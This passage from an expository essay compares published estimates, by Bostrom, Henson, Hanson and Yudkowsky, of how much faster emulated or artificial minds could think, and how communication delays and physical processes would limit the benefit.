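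An artificial mind could be faster on some tasks than any accelerated copy of a brain. In the passage that AI Impacts reproduces, Bostrom argues that brains are bad at long sequential calculations and that many useful algorithms are hard to divide into parallel parts. A person might take two minutes to multiply two long numbers on paper, while a processor takes about a nanosecond, which is about 100 billion times faster. A mind that could use such circuits directly would do arithmetic far faster without thinking faster in general, so no single value of k would describe its speedup.

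### Dealing with the outside world

In *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, the engineer Keith Henson estimates that uploaded people could run a million times faster, and perhaps 100 million. He treats the brain as a computer with a clock rate of about 200 cycles a second and compares it with hardware running at 200 million cycles a second. He assumes that one clock cycle can replace one cycle of the brain, which is the same weakness as in Bostrom's comparison of components.

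Light would take 0.13 seconds to travel around the Earth, or about a day and a half for a mind at k = 10^6. This is also the shortest possible wait for a reply from the opposite side of the planet if the signals follow the surface. (Henson gives three days, which is about twice the correct figure.) A reply from the Moon would take a subjective month.

Henson concludes that very fast minds would live close together. If replies must arrive within two subjective seconds, a community of minds running a million times faster than people can be no more than 300 metres across. He imagines it as a hollow sphere in the deep ocean, where cold water could carry away the heat of up to 28 million minds. Hanson calculates that emulations running 1,000 times faster than people would need to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. He expects most emulations to run at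 about that speed, even though he thinks running them a million times faster than people would cost no more per thought.

Physical work does not speed up along with the mind. Bacteria that take 12 hours to grow would take almost 1,400 subjective years at k = 10^6. If a year-long project includes a month of waiting for experiments, faster thinking cannot shorten it to less than a month. Smaller bodies would speed up movement, because small limbs swing faster than large ones, but they would not speed up chemical reactions or cell growth. Hanson suggests that a body about a millimetre tall would suit a mind at k = 1,000.

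One reader of Henson's essay replied that a mind running 1,000 times faster could manage 1,000 times as many projects at once. That would keep it busy, but each project would still take as long as its slowest experiment. A stronger reply is that much valuable work needs little contact with the outside world. Mathematics, programming and analyzing existing data consist almost entirely of thinking and computing, although any software the mind uses would also have to run faster. Hanson imagines very fast individuals or small teams spending their subjective lifetimes on a single software system. Fifty subjective years of such work would take 18 days at k = 1,000 and 26 minutes at k = 10^6.

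Even so, Hanson does not expect faster minds alone to make the economy grow much faster. His estimate that an economy of emulations would double every few weeks depends mainly on how quickly factories can produce copies of themselves, and a faster mind does not make machinery work faster.

### The estimates compared

The table gives the value of k that each comparison or calculation implies. Bostrom's two rows come from his comparison of parts, and he presents neither as a forecast.

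| Author | Assumed limit | k | Weakest premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Processor clock rate compared with neural firing rate | 10 million | One clock cycle can replace one firing |
| Bostrom | Speed of light compared with speed of nerve signals | 2.5 million | Processing and cooling can keep up with the signals |
| Henson | 200-megahertz hardware compared with a 200-hertz brain | 1 million, perhaps 100 million | One clock cycle can replace one cycle of the brain |
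| Yudkowsky (2008) | Heat per synaptic operation | 1 million | An operation needs no more energy when it is faster |
| Hanson, top cheap speed | 10,000 switchings of 1.5 picoseconds per neural response | 1 million | 10,000 switchings are enough, and energy and cooling are cheap |
| Hanson, maximum speed | Costs that rise ever more steeply | Perhaps 1 billion | A neural response can fit into about 13 of the fastest switchings |
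| Yudkowsky and Soares, lowest figure | 1,000 switchings per neural pulse, at a billion a second | 10,000 | Computing whether a neuron fires adds little time |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, higher figures | No specific limit | Millions or billions | Signal delay and heat allow it |
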